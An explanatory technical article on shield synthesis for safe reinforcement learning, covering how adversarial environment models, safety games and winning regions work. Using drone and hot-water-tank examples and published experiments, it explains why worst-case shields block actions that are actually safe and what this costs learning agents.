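# Adversarial environment models in shield synthesis and the conservatism they cause

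## What is a shield, and why does it treat its environment as an opponent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes the current state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, to collect more reward. The agent's environment is everything it does not control, such as wind, friction, other vehicles and people.

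The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

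The agent does not know P at first. It learns what its actions do by taking them, and some of them cause harm. A designer can penalize crashes heavily, but the agent then learns to avoid them by crashing a few times. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, nothing guarantees that the agent will never choose an unsafe action.

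A shield is a component outside the agent that restricts or replaces the agent's actions so that no run ever violates a safety specification. Engineers compute it from that specification and a model of the environment. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions at every step, and the agent chooses freely among them. A post-shield checks each action the agent chooses and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, whereas a post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning. Both keep safety separate from performance, so the shield contains no information about rewards, and the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands.

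The idea of a shield came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed shields for reactive systems, which respond to a continuing stream of inputs. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road, with so many sensors and optimisations that full verification may be infeasible. The shield reads the controller's output and corrects it in the same instant if, for example, both roads would get a green light, or an emergency vehicle is approaching and some light is not red. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) replaced the controller with a learning agent.

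### The specification and the abstraction

A safety specification is a rule whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. Examples are "the drone never hits a building" and "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has flown without arriving, it might still arrive. Adding a thirty-minute deadline makes it a safety specification. A rule that involves memory, like the one about the valve, translates into a small automaton that follows the run and enters an error state when a violation occurs. Running this automaton alongside the model reduces every safety specification to the requirement that the system never enter certain unsafe states.

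The model is a finite abstraction that allows every safety-relevant behaviour of the real environment, and possibly more. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The abstraction includes these ranges, but not how often each flow rate occurs. It also leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

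Since the valve must hold each setting for three seconds, the tank's shield stops the valve from opening whenever the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and the specification requires it to stay below that. Somebody would probably be drawing water, so the tank probably would not overflow. But the abstraction allows for no outflow, and the shield must cover every case the abstraction allows.

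### From a decision process to a game

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the construction with a drone that delivers a package over a grid. Columns are numbered from west to east, rows are lettered from south to north starting at A, and some cells contain buildings, including 5A and 5B. The wind blows from the southwest, so the drone may move diagonally instead of straight. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and hits the building in 5B with probability 1 − p. If it flies east, it hits the building in 5A or 5B.

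Deleting the probabilities from this MDP and keeping the arrows turns it into a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and a second player, the environment, picks one of the outcomes that had a probability above zero. For example, when the drone flies north from 3A, the environment can choose 3B or 4B. The result is a safety game, a game on a finite graph in which the agent tries to stay in safe states forever and the environment tries to force it out. The conversion deliberately discards how likely each outcome is, so the game is the same whether the wind diverts the drone 1% or 99% of the time.

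In this game, cell 4A is dangerous even though no building stands there. Whether the agent moves north or east, the environment can reply with 5B, which ends in a crash.

Cells further from the wall can be dangerous too, and to find them one works backwards from the crash. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Then compute, again and again,

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, some reply of the environment leads from s into Dᵢ }

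until a round adds nothing new. The two players enter this formula differently. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, put it in terms of whose turn it is: a position where the adversary moves is lost for the defender as soon as one successor is lost, but a position where the defender moves is lost only when every successor is. The computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

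A small grid is enough to show a complete run. Suppose the building fills cells 5A to 5D, every cell from row E upward counts as safe, and the drone can move only north or east, the two moves that Könighofer and colleagues draw. D₀ then consists of the four building cells.

The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C. Cell 4B is added for the same reason as 4A, since the environment can answer either move from it with 5C, and 4C is added because of 5D. Cell 4D is not added, because moving north from there leads to 4E or 5E, and both are clear of the building.

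The second round adds 3A and 3B, one column further west, to the set. From 3A, north leads to 3B or 4B and east leads to 4A or 4B, so the environment can always choose 4B, which is already in the set. From 3B, it can always choose 4C, which is also in the set. Cell 3C stays out because north from there leads to 3D or 4D, and neither is in the set.

The third round adds only 2A, because the environment can push the drone from there to 3B whichever of the two moves the drone makes. The fourth round adds nothing, because a drone flying north from 1A lands in 1B or 2B, and neither is dangerous. The computation therefore stops with six dangerous cells, 4A, 4B, 4C, 3A, 3B and 2A. Könighofer and colleagues also find three layers of danger in their picture, and they trace a drone that leaves 2A heading north while the environment diverts it to the northeast. On the grid here, that path runs from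 2A through 3B and 4C into the wall at 5D.

4A is dangerous because the drone is restricted to two moves. If it could reliably fly west, it could back away from the wall.

The states that remain form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. It contains ten of the sixteen cells west of the building in rows A to D. In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the agent in this region however the environment responds. In 2B the drone may fly north, to 2C or 3C, but not east, because the wind could leave it in 3B. In 1A it may fly north but not east, because it could end up in 2A. A pilot might find this ban odd, since 2A is still three columns from the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues compare such early restrictions to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal happens. Every state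 in the winning region has at least one permitted action, so an agent that starts there always has one available.

If the drone takes off from 2A, outside the winning region, no shield exists with this wind and these two moves. The specification is then unrealizable, meaning that no system can satisfy it against every behaviour of the environment. Hsain and Almuhammadi stress that finite safety games are determined, which means that from every position exactly one of the players has a winning strategy. A start outside the winning region therefore proves that no safe strategy exists in that model, not just that the search failed to find one. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirements where possible.

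### Why the environment plays against the agent

A shield's guarantee must hold whatever the environment does. Synthesis therefore treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst reply for the agent, because a guarantee that holds for the worst reply at every step also holds for all the others. This does not assume that the real environment is hostile. Wind, for example, can be modeled as a drone's opponent although it has no intention of making the drone crash. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, 2015) calls a fully antagonistic environment a "bold abstraction of reality", since a real environment usually has some goal of its own. The paper explains the abstraction's popularity by its being simple and sound, because a strategy that wins against an antagonist also wins against an environment that pursues any other objective.

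One reason to treat the environment as an opponent is that its probabilities are often unknown. Könighofer and colleagues observe that there may not be enough data to derive them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that practitioners seldom know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Estimating them from samples introduces statistical errors, and a shield that treats the estimates as exact loses its guarantee. It is often much easier to establish which outcomes are possible. An engineer who has never measured a building's water use can still determine the maximum flow from the pipe. That gives her no basis for calling one possible flow more likely than another, but the game doesn't require probabilities.

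The other reason to treat the environment as an opponent is that a single proof then covers many environments. Alshiekh and colleagues show that their shield enforces the specification on every MDP that fits the abstraction, so it doesn't have to be recomputed if the probabilities turn out to be different. The drone's shield is valid in a light breeze and in a gale, provided the model includes every move the wind can cause. It also stays valid if the wind changes from day to day or comes in streaks, which an MDP with fixed probabilities on the same grid could not express.

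The same treatment extends to other agents. In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues add a second drone and model it as trying to collide with the first. This lets them guarantee that the drones won't collide however the second one behaves, though they have no reason to think it would be hostile. In some applications the other player really is hostile, as in Hsain and Almuhammadi's network-defence game, where it represents an attacker who compromises computers, but the mathematics is the same. Shielding tools now offer adversarial modelling as an option. In Tempest, the synthesis tool described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), a user who wants worst-case guarantees can replace probabilistic transitions with adversarial choices. The user also specifies which players' actions the shield guards, and the tool lets all the other players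 act against them.

The opponent can make only the moves that the model contains, so the shield's guarantee covers only those moves. On the grid above, the opponent can push the drone only to the northeast, and the shield doesn't protect against a wind from the east. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the agent counts as having won from then on, because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction.

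The model, however, treats rare events the same as common ones, and Könighofer and colleagues concede that this may be overly conservative. The ban on flying east from 1A is an example. Suppose the wind diverts one move in twenty. After flying east, the drone lands in 2A with probability 0.95. If it then heads north, it crashes only if the wind diverts it three times in a row, which has probability 0.05³. The total risk is about one in 8,400. A shield that tolerated risks below some threshold could allow the move. The worst-case shield blocks it, even though Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields of this kind interfere as little as possible relative to the abstraction.

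## Why does a minimally interfering shield still forbid safe actions?

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields, correctness and minimal interference. A shield is correct if no run of the environment, agent and shield together violates the specification, and if the agent always has at least one action left. Correctness follows from the construction, since a run can leave the winning region only if the environment does something the abstraction rules out.

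A minimally interfering shield blocks an action only if the action could endanger safety. In the second proof, this danger is assessed in the abstraction, which may contain dangers that the real environment lacks. The shield can therefore be conservative, meaning that it can block actions that would have been safe in the real environment.

### The proof of minimal interference

Suppose the shield blocks an action after some history of states and actions. Alshiekh and colleagues then construct another environment, an MDP called M′, whose states are essentially those of the abstraction. Whenever the agent acts, M′ draws the next state uniformly at random from the states the abstraction allows. M′ therefore conforms to the abstraction. It is also consistent with the history, because every finite sequence of events that the abstraction allows has a nonzero probability in M′.

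Suppose the agent takes the blocked action in M′. The shield blocked it because the environment player in the safety game could then force a violation, which would occur after finitely many steps. In M′ the replies are random, but each has a positive probability, so they could all match the environment player's choices. If the environment player can force the violation within n steps and never has more than k outcomes to choose from, the probability of a violation is at least 1/kⁿ, whatever the agent does after the blocked action. A shield that permitted the action would therefore fail in M′, and neither the abstraction nor the history rules out M′ as the real environment.

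In the hot-water tank example, the shield refuses to open the valve at 94 litres. The abstraction allows the level to rise by 0, 1 or 2 litres in each second with the valve open, so M′ gives each of these a probability of one third. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, and the level reaches 100 litres only if it rises by 2 litres every second, which has a probability of 1/27. No real household uses water the way M′ does, but the proof requires only that the abstraction allows M′.

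Experience does not make the shield less conservative unless somebody changes the abstraction. Suppose the inflow has never exceeded 1 litre per second in a year of operation. M′ could also have produced that record, though with a minute probability, so the shield still forbids opening the valve at 94 litres.

A better algorithm would not let the shield allow more actions either. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) restates a known theorem that every winning strategy in a safety game obeys the one rule the shield enforces, which is never to leave the winning region. To allow more actions and still rule out violations completely, the shield therefore needs an environment model that excludes M′.

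### The water tank in full

The tank is small enough to work out by hand in whole litres and whole seconds. The safe levels are 1 to 99 litres, since the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, the level changes by 0 to +2 litres with the valve open and by −1 to 0 litres with it closed.

A state of the game consists of the water level, from 0 to 99, and how long the valve has been open or closed. The valve can have been in either position for one second, two seconds, or three or more, which gives six possibilities at each of the 100 levels, or 600 states. Adding one state for a violation and one for an environment that contradicts the abstraction gives the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

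The opening threshold is the highest safe level minus three seconds of full inflow, 99 − 3 · 2 = 93. The closing threshold is the lowest safe level plus three seconds of full demand, 1 + 3 · 1 = 4, so the shield permits closing only at 4 or above. Once a setting has lasted three seconds, the agent decides each second whether to keep it, and may leave the valve open at levels up to 97 and closed at levels down to 2.

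Working backwards from the unsafe levels gives the same thresholds. Only nine states at safe levels are lost. They are levels 96 to 99 with the valve open for one second, levels 98 and 99 with it open for two, levels 1 and 2 with it closed for one second, and level 1 with it closed for two. Alshiekh and colleagues trace one path through these states, starting at level 3 with the valve open long enough to be closed. If the agent closes it, the users may draw a litre every second, and the level falls to 2, then 1, then 0. They concede that the level might just as well stay the same for a second, in which case nothing bad happens, but the shield cannot rely on that.

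If the real flows can take every value in the assumed ranges, in any order, every action this shield blocks carries a real risk. The shield may also block safe actions when the ranges are wrong.

Suppose the engineer doesn't know the pipe's maximum inflow and cautiously assumes 10 litres per second. The opening threshold becomes 99 − 3 · 10 = 69. The shield now blocks opening the valve at every level from 70 to 93, although the real inflow could never make the tank overflow from there. It also closes an open valve as soon as the level passes 89, so a tank that starts half full never gets beyond 91 litres. The guarantee and the minimal interference theorem still hold, because M′ is now a tank whose inlet can deliver 10 litres per second.

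If the model assumes a maximum inflow of 1 litre per second when the true maximum is 2, the threshold moves the other way, to 99 − 3 · 1 = 96. The resulting shield blocks fewer actions than the correct one, but it is unsafe. If the agent opens the valve at 96 and nobody draws water, the level reaches 98 after one second and 100 after two, and the valve still has to stay open for a third. A level of 98 after one second is impossible under the model, so the guarantee no longer applies from that point.

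Lowering the assumed minimum inflow has the most drastic effect. If the engineer allows for a failure of the mains and sets the minimum inflow through the open valve to 0, the level can fall by a litre per second whether the valve is open or closed. Level 0 is unsafe, so level 1 is lost, because the environment can make the tank fall to 0 under either setting. Level 2 is lost because the environment can force the tank to level 1, and so on up to 99. The winning region is therefore empty, and no shield exists for any starting level. Raising the assumed maximum by 8 litres per second removed 24 of the levels at which the agent could open the valve, whereas lowering the minimum by 1 litre per second removed all of them.

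When the winning region is empty, an engineer needs an explanation they can check. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of environment moves that leads to a violation whatever the system does. In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at every step and the system picks a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be smaller than x. The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2. Their method uses a solver to check for such a sequence of length 1, then length 2, and so on.

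For a tank that starts at 50 litres, such an explanation would be fifty seconds with no supply and full demand. The engineer can then ask whether that could happen. If the mains can fail for that long while people keep drawing water, the verdict is right, because no valve controller can keep the tank from running dry. Otherwise, the model is wrong to include this case.

### Behaviour that exists only in the model

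The simplest source of conservatism is a model that allows something the real environment never does, such as the assumed inflow of 10 litres per second. Engineers often build in such margins deliberately. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) computed shields for a car in the CARLA driving simulator. Their game represented distance and speed only in whole steps, so they overestimated cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking to make sure the game covered the simulator's continuous motion.

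A model with exact physical data can still allow behaviour that is impossible in the real system if it rounds the state. Suppose that the tank's model has the correct flow ranges but records the level only in cells of ten litres, 0–9, 10–19 and so on up to 90–99. One cell leads to another whenever some level in the first can lead to some level in the second. A level of 79 can rise to 81 within a second, so cell 70–79 leads to cell 80–89. Similarly, 80–89 leads to 90–99, and 90–99 leads to an overflow. The model therefore allows the tank to go from cell 70–79 to an overflow in three seconds, although the real tank gains at most 6 litres in that time. The shield has to block opening from 70 upwards, as it would if the inflow could be 10 litres per second. It also has to block closing below 40, because it must treat the whole cell 0–9, which contains level 0, as unsafe. In effect, the environment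 player can choose a new water level within the current cell every second.

With cells of 25 litres, the winning region is empty. If the valve stays open while the level is in the top quarter, the tank may overflow. If the agent closes it, the level in the model may drop by one quarter in each of the next three seconds and reach the quarter that contains level 0.

The same thing happens in industrial models. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied an oil pump that feeds a reservoir. The volume must stay between two limits, consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random deviations, and the pump must stay off for two seconds after every shutdown. On a grid of about 280,000 cells, their algorithm classified the starting state as unsafe, so it produced no shield. On a grid of 1.1 million cells it found one, and tests revealed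 no violation. In a car-following model, the first attempt failed with 190,000 cells and later ones succeeded with 1.5 million.

They determined which cells lead to which by simulating the system from sample points in each cell. This can miss transitions, so their evidence for safety is statistical. But a missed transition only makes a shield more permissive, so sampling cannot explain the failures on coarse grids. In their voltage converter, a coarse grid with two sample points per dimension produced a shield that passed its tests. With three or four points, the algorithm found more transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe.

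Finer grids take much more computation, since each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, report that a coarse grid is rarely good enough and a fine one is usually infeasible to compute. They change the system's coordinates so that the cell borders line up better with its motion and with the safety rule, which lets them use a coarse grid. Another option is to refine the model only where it matters. One solver in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) starts with a model that leaves out some of the variables and lets the environment player choose their values. It then splits an abstract state into the part from which the environment can force a loss and the part from which it cannot. Each split adds the second part to the agent's winning set.

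A shield can also forbid safe actions because of how it treats states outside the model's range. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for computing shields and tests it on a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The grid covers heights up to 11 metres and speeds up to 13 metres per second, but the ball can leave this range. The shield lets the player hit a fast ball if the tool treats leaving the range as safe, and forbids the hit if the tool treats it as unsafe. An automatic setting decides between the two by sampling states outside the range. One sample is a ball that has stopped, yet is 22 metres up with a velocity of 26 metres per second. Samples like this make the tool choose the stricter shield, although the ball may never reach such a state.

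A better model removes all of this conservatism, but more data does not automatically give a better model. To permit opening at a higher level, the engineer has to show that a given inflow is impossible. The diameter of the pipe can show this because it limits the inflow, whereas even a year of measurements shows only that the inflow has not occurred yet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no number of samples proves that a transition is absent. They get around this by assuming that every transition that exists has at least some known minimum probability, so that enough samples would have revealed it.

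Their own shields, which limit the probability of a violation, are also optimal only relative to a model. They compute a set of MDPs that contains the real one with high confidence, and the shield must keep the risk below the limit in every MDP in the set. With few samples, the set was sometimes so large that no shield existed. As the samples increased, the set shrank and the shield became less restrictive. Merging states can also make a shield suboptimal. A policy may be safe only because it acts differently in two real situations that the abstraction merges, and a shield based only on the abstraction may be unable to certify it.

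### A fresh worst case at every step

In a safety game, the environment's earlier replies don't restrict its later ones. The tank with a minimum inflow of 0 has no winning region because the supply can fail every second, forever. If the engineer knows that the supply will fail for at most 20 seconds in total, adding a counter of those seconds to the model restores the winning region. A tank that starts at 21 litres or more can then survive all 20 seconds with the valve open, and the agent may close the valve at 24 litres or above before any failure has occurred. The counter multiplies the number of states in the game by about 21.

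Theorists have studied this difference in robust MDPs, which are MDPs with sets of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the operations researcher Garud Iyengar distinguished a static opponent, which must repeat its earlier choice whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state, from a dynamic one, which can choose differently each time. Iyengar proved that the agent's best worst-case reward is the same against both, provided that the opponent's choice in one state does not limit its choices in other states. A similar result exists for the probability of reaching a given state. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's explanation that if the agent follows a fixed rule, the best response of an opponent that is free to vary its choices is to keep them the same.

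To be less conservative, the shield therefore needs knowledge that carries over from one state to another. Forbidding the environment to change its replies does not provide this. Suppose the inflow is an unknown constant, either 1 or 2 litres per second, at every water level. The agent can open the valve at 50 litres and read a flow meter. If the meter shows 1, the shield may from then on permit opening the valve at levels up to 96 litres. If the model allows the inflow at 96 litres to differ from the inflow at 50, the shield cannot infer one from the other, and the threshold stays at 93. A model that includes the connection between levels removes this conservatism, as long as the connection is real.

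### Rare events and an unlimited horizon

Suppose now that the model is perfect. The inflow really can be 2 litres per second, and once in 10,000 openings nobody draws any water for the three seconds that follow. The shield still forbids opening the valve at 94, because the real tank, and not just M′, could then overflow. An engineer who wants to open the valve at 94 has to accept a small risk of overflow instead of requiring that it never happen.

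Opening the valve would have done no harm in nearly every run, but the shield blocks it in all of them. One could still say that the shield is not conservative, since the blocked action is, strictly speaking, unsafe.

The guarantee also has no time limit, which makes rare events matter more. Könighofer and colleagues observe that an event with a tiny but constant probability per step will eventually happen with probability one. If each opening carries a one in 10,000 risk of overflow, the probability of at least one overflow is 63% after 10,000 openings and 99.995% after 100,000. Even a shield that tolerates some risk is therefore almost as strict as an absolute one if it has to limit the risk over an infinite future. For this reason, shields that tolerate risk often limit the horizon to a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of the battery.

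Limiting the horizon can also make an absolute shield possible. No shield exists for the tank with a minimum inflow of 0 if the guarantee has no time limit. If the guarantee has to hold for only one minute, a tank with at least 61 litres and a closed valve is safe, since the users can draw at most 60. The model is the same, but the guarantee is weaker. When the minute ends, the tank may be down to its last litre and could run dry in the next second, so a limited horizon is dangerous unless the system shuts down at that point.

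### Hidden and delayed information

So far, the shield could always observe the current state. If it can't, it has to account for every state that fits the observations. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute shields that keep track of this set of possible states and permit an action only if the agent can stay safe from all of them. They use a theorem that whether an agent can stay safe depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. For example, they mention that switching on a light is safe in most situations but not when gas is leaking. If a leak is possible, the shield forbids switching on the light, whether the probability of a leak is one half or one in a million.

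Delay creates the same kind of uncertainty. Suppose the tank's sensor reports the level one second late. The valve has been open for a while and the reading is 96. By now the level may be 98, and another second of full inflow would bring it to 100. The shield has to close the valve, although with an up-to-date sensor it could leave it open at 96 or even 97.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured the effect in a grid world, where a robot collects treasures while a child, moving partly at random, chases it. The shield has to prevent every collision. Without delay, the robot collected 42.5 treasures on average in 2,000 steps and the shield intervened 90.9 times. With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 26.8 and the shield intervened 122.0 times. The robot had to keep further away from the child's last known position, because the child could have moved closer since then. In their driving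 tests, longer delays also made the shield brake earlier. The shield switched on and off several times in a single run, because the worst case it prepared for often did not happen.

A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the winning region can only shrink as the delay grows. A faster sensor reverses this by shortening the delay. A better model reverses it only in part, by narrowing down what may have happened since the last reading, and an absolute guarantee must allow for whatever uncertainty remains. In their tests with pedestrians, Cano Córdoba and colleagues assumed that a person can move one metre in half a second, so after a delay of a second and a half, a pedestrian may be three metres closer than the car's last reading. Assuming a slower walk would allow the car to brake later, but the assumed speed is already too low to cover a child who runs at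 three metres per second.

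## What does worst-case shielding cost a learning agent?

An agent loses something from a blocked action only if it would have gained by taking it. To measure a shield's effect, researchers train the same agent with and without the shield and compare the final reward, the number of safety violations during training, and the number of episodes (complete attempts at the task) the agent needs. This comparison shows whether the shield is worth having. To isolate the loss caused by the worst-case assumptions, researchers need to compare the shield with a less cautious one, and fewer experiments do this.

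### Opponents, wind and a cliff

Könighofer and colleagues compared a learning agent with and without a worst-case shield, modelling a second drone as trying to collide with the agent's drone. The agent delivers packages on a grid and receives a reward at the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and reached about the same final reward as the unshielded agent in a fraction of the training time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the second drone, but only after colliding with it. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the shield handling the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone.

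Pranger and Könighofer obtained a similar result in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds for testing shields. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 if an adversary catches it, and loses 0.01 per step. The shield tolerates no risk and assumes that the adversary hunts the agent, although the adversary follows a fixed route. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept evading the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to evade it, so its reward stayed low and it kept getting caught.

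In both experiments, a worst-case shield was better than none. Neither experiment tested a shield with a more accurate model of the adversary, such as one that includes its patrol route. That shield might save a few steps by letting the agent pass close behind the adversary, so how much the worst-case assumption reduces performance remains unknown.

Könighofer and colleagues did measure how a strict shield affects learning in their other drone experiment, where the danger is wind. Each cell of the grid has its own wind direction, and at every step the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. They trained one agent without a shield and three with shields that permit a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps. The lower the permitted risk, the fewer violations occurred in training. But the agents allowed some risk learned faster and collected more reward than both the unshielded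 agent and the zero-risk agent.

The agents' routes explain the result. The unshielded agent took the shortest and narrowest path and ran a considerable risk of hitting a building. The shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 still let the drone fly between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls. The zero-risk shield forced it to take the longest route, around a building.

A small tolerance makes such a large difference because a single displacement causes a crash only when the drone is right next to a wall. As in the earlier grid example, a drone farther from the wall crashes only after several displacements in a row. A threshold of 0.03 allows that risk, which a threshold of zero would rule out.

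MiniGridSafe also contains a cliff with slippery tiles, where the agent slips with a probability of 0.1 and may fall into lava. Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 there. Both shielded agents earned a high reward early in training with few falls, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling. An agent can therefore earn a high reward even under a strict threshold, but they tested no zero-risk shield on the cliff, so the experiment doesn't show how worst-case shielding would affect reward there.

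### Why blocking actions speeds up learning

Carr and colleagues had already found this speed-up in six grid tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only at the goal learns little until it gets there, and an untrained agent, which acts more or less at random, seldom does. In Obstacle, a maze with hidden traps, a random agent without the shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. In Evade, where a faster robot pursues the agent, a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of attempts without the shield and 8% with it.

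Penalties can also stop an unshielded agent from learning the task. In Avoid, the agent must cross a grid patrolled by robots. The best policy earns 991, but the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner the robots couldn't reach and earned −100.

Carr and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an agent that can enter three regions. The first always leads to the goal, the second is a harmless dead end, and the third may lead to the goal but carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random spends only a third of its episodes in the first region, the one it should learn about. Their shield closes the other two, so every episode is useful. Part of the gain comes from closing the dead end, which a shield for a pure safety specification would leave open because it is harmless.

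How much a shield helps depends on how hard the task is to learn. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see everything, it quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. In Evade, the shield made a random agent eight times as likely to succeed but improved learning only marginally. It seldom restricted the agent, and many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. Carr and colleagues note that blocking actions with such a small risk of collision could in principle lower performance.

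They also tested whether an agent can drop an overly conservative shield and keep its benefit. The table shows how often the agent violated the specification over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training by Carr and colleagues | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
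| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues conclude that agents remain safe after learning with a shield, but this holds only approximately, and only if the shield is removed gradually. An agent that has never been able to take a blocked action has no experience of what it does, so it starts making the mistakes the shield prevented if the shield is removed all at once. During gradual removal, the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and learns from the penalty. The agent whose shield was removed gradually earned about as much reward as the one that kept its shield. They propose gradual removal for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. Where a single violation is unacceptable, the shield has to stay, and the agent remains subject to its conservatism.

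### The limit on what a shielded agent can learn

An agent that keeps its shield can learn only policies that use permitted actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the environment together with a fixed shield is again an MDP. A learning algorithm that converges on MDPs therefore converges here too, but to the best permitted policy. If J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, then

max { J(π) : π uses only permitted actions } ≤ max { J(π) : π is any policy }.

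The difference between the two sides is the lasting cost of the shield, and no amount of further training removes it.

Shielding does not reduce the best return an agent can achieve if some optimal policy uses only permitted actions. Because the shield interferes minimally, it causes a lasting loss only when every optimal policy takes some risk in the shield's model. The route between the buildings in the wind experiment was such a risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield may still block most actions.

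In practice the agent may not even reach the best policy the shield permits. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can hinder the exploration that good policies require, and that seeing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent learns something false if the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to the agent's original choice. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting it to the action the shield carried out.

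Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues observed the effect on exploration in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their shield is given the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent learns. It normally blocks actions whose risk exceeds 5% under the worst probabilities compatible with its estimates. When the agent could explore only within the shield, it eventually stopped trying new actions after the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of five environments, this kept it from discovering better routes. Their algorithm therefore sometimes takes a random action that the shield forbids, which gives up strict safety during training.

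Caution about less explored states did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because less explored states looked riskier, although a safer route may have existed.

### How large the loss can be

The starkest contrast comes from a two-agent task in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026). The agents move on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles. Each has to reach its own target, sees only two cells in each direction, and cannot communicate. Yang and Yoshida compared two shields, both of which prevented every collision. The cautious shield permits an action only if it is safe in all situations that could have arisen, while the permissive shield first uses what the agents currently observe to rule out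 some of those situations. The agents chose at random among the permitted actions.

Without a shield, the agents collided in 72.7% of runs and reached their targets in 27.3%. They succeeded in 92.9% of runs with the permissive shield but only 5.1% with the cautious one, which often forced them to stay where they were. Both shields protect equally well against collisions, so the difference in success is due entirely to the cautious shield's conservatism. Trained agents would do better than random ones, but training cannot help an agent when the shield only allows it to stay still.

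In 41.4% of runs with three agents that saw only one cell in each direction, the permissive shield reached a point where it could not guarantee that any action was safe. This never happened with the cautious shield, but its agents reached their targets in only 0.6% of runs, compared with 25.6% for the permissive shield.

Some of the reward lost to shielding is due to avoiding real danger rather than to conservatism. In one of the environments used by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. The unshielded agent took the dangerous road and earned 9.57, with a 40.1% probability of an accident. The shielded agent earned 5.12, almost 50% less, with no risk of an accident.

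Their Gravity environment separates the two kinds of loss. The agent visits a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later ones are riskier to reach. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 points, but 99.2% of episodes ended unsafely. With a shield that was given the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes ended unsafely. With a shield that had to estimate them, the unsafe rate was similar, at 4.0%, but the agent earned only 8.27. The first drop, about 10 points, came from reducing a real danger. The second, about 12, came from not knowing the probabilities, though some of it may be due to the learning process, since the agent had to readjust whenever the shield changed.

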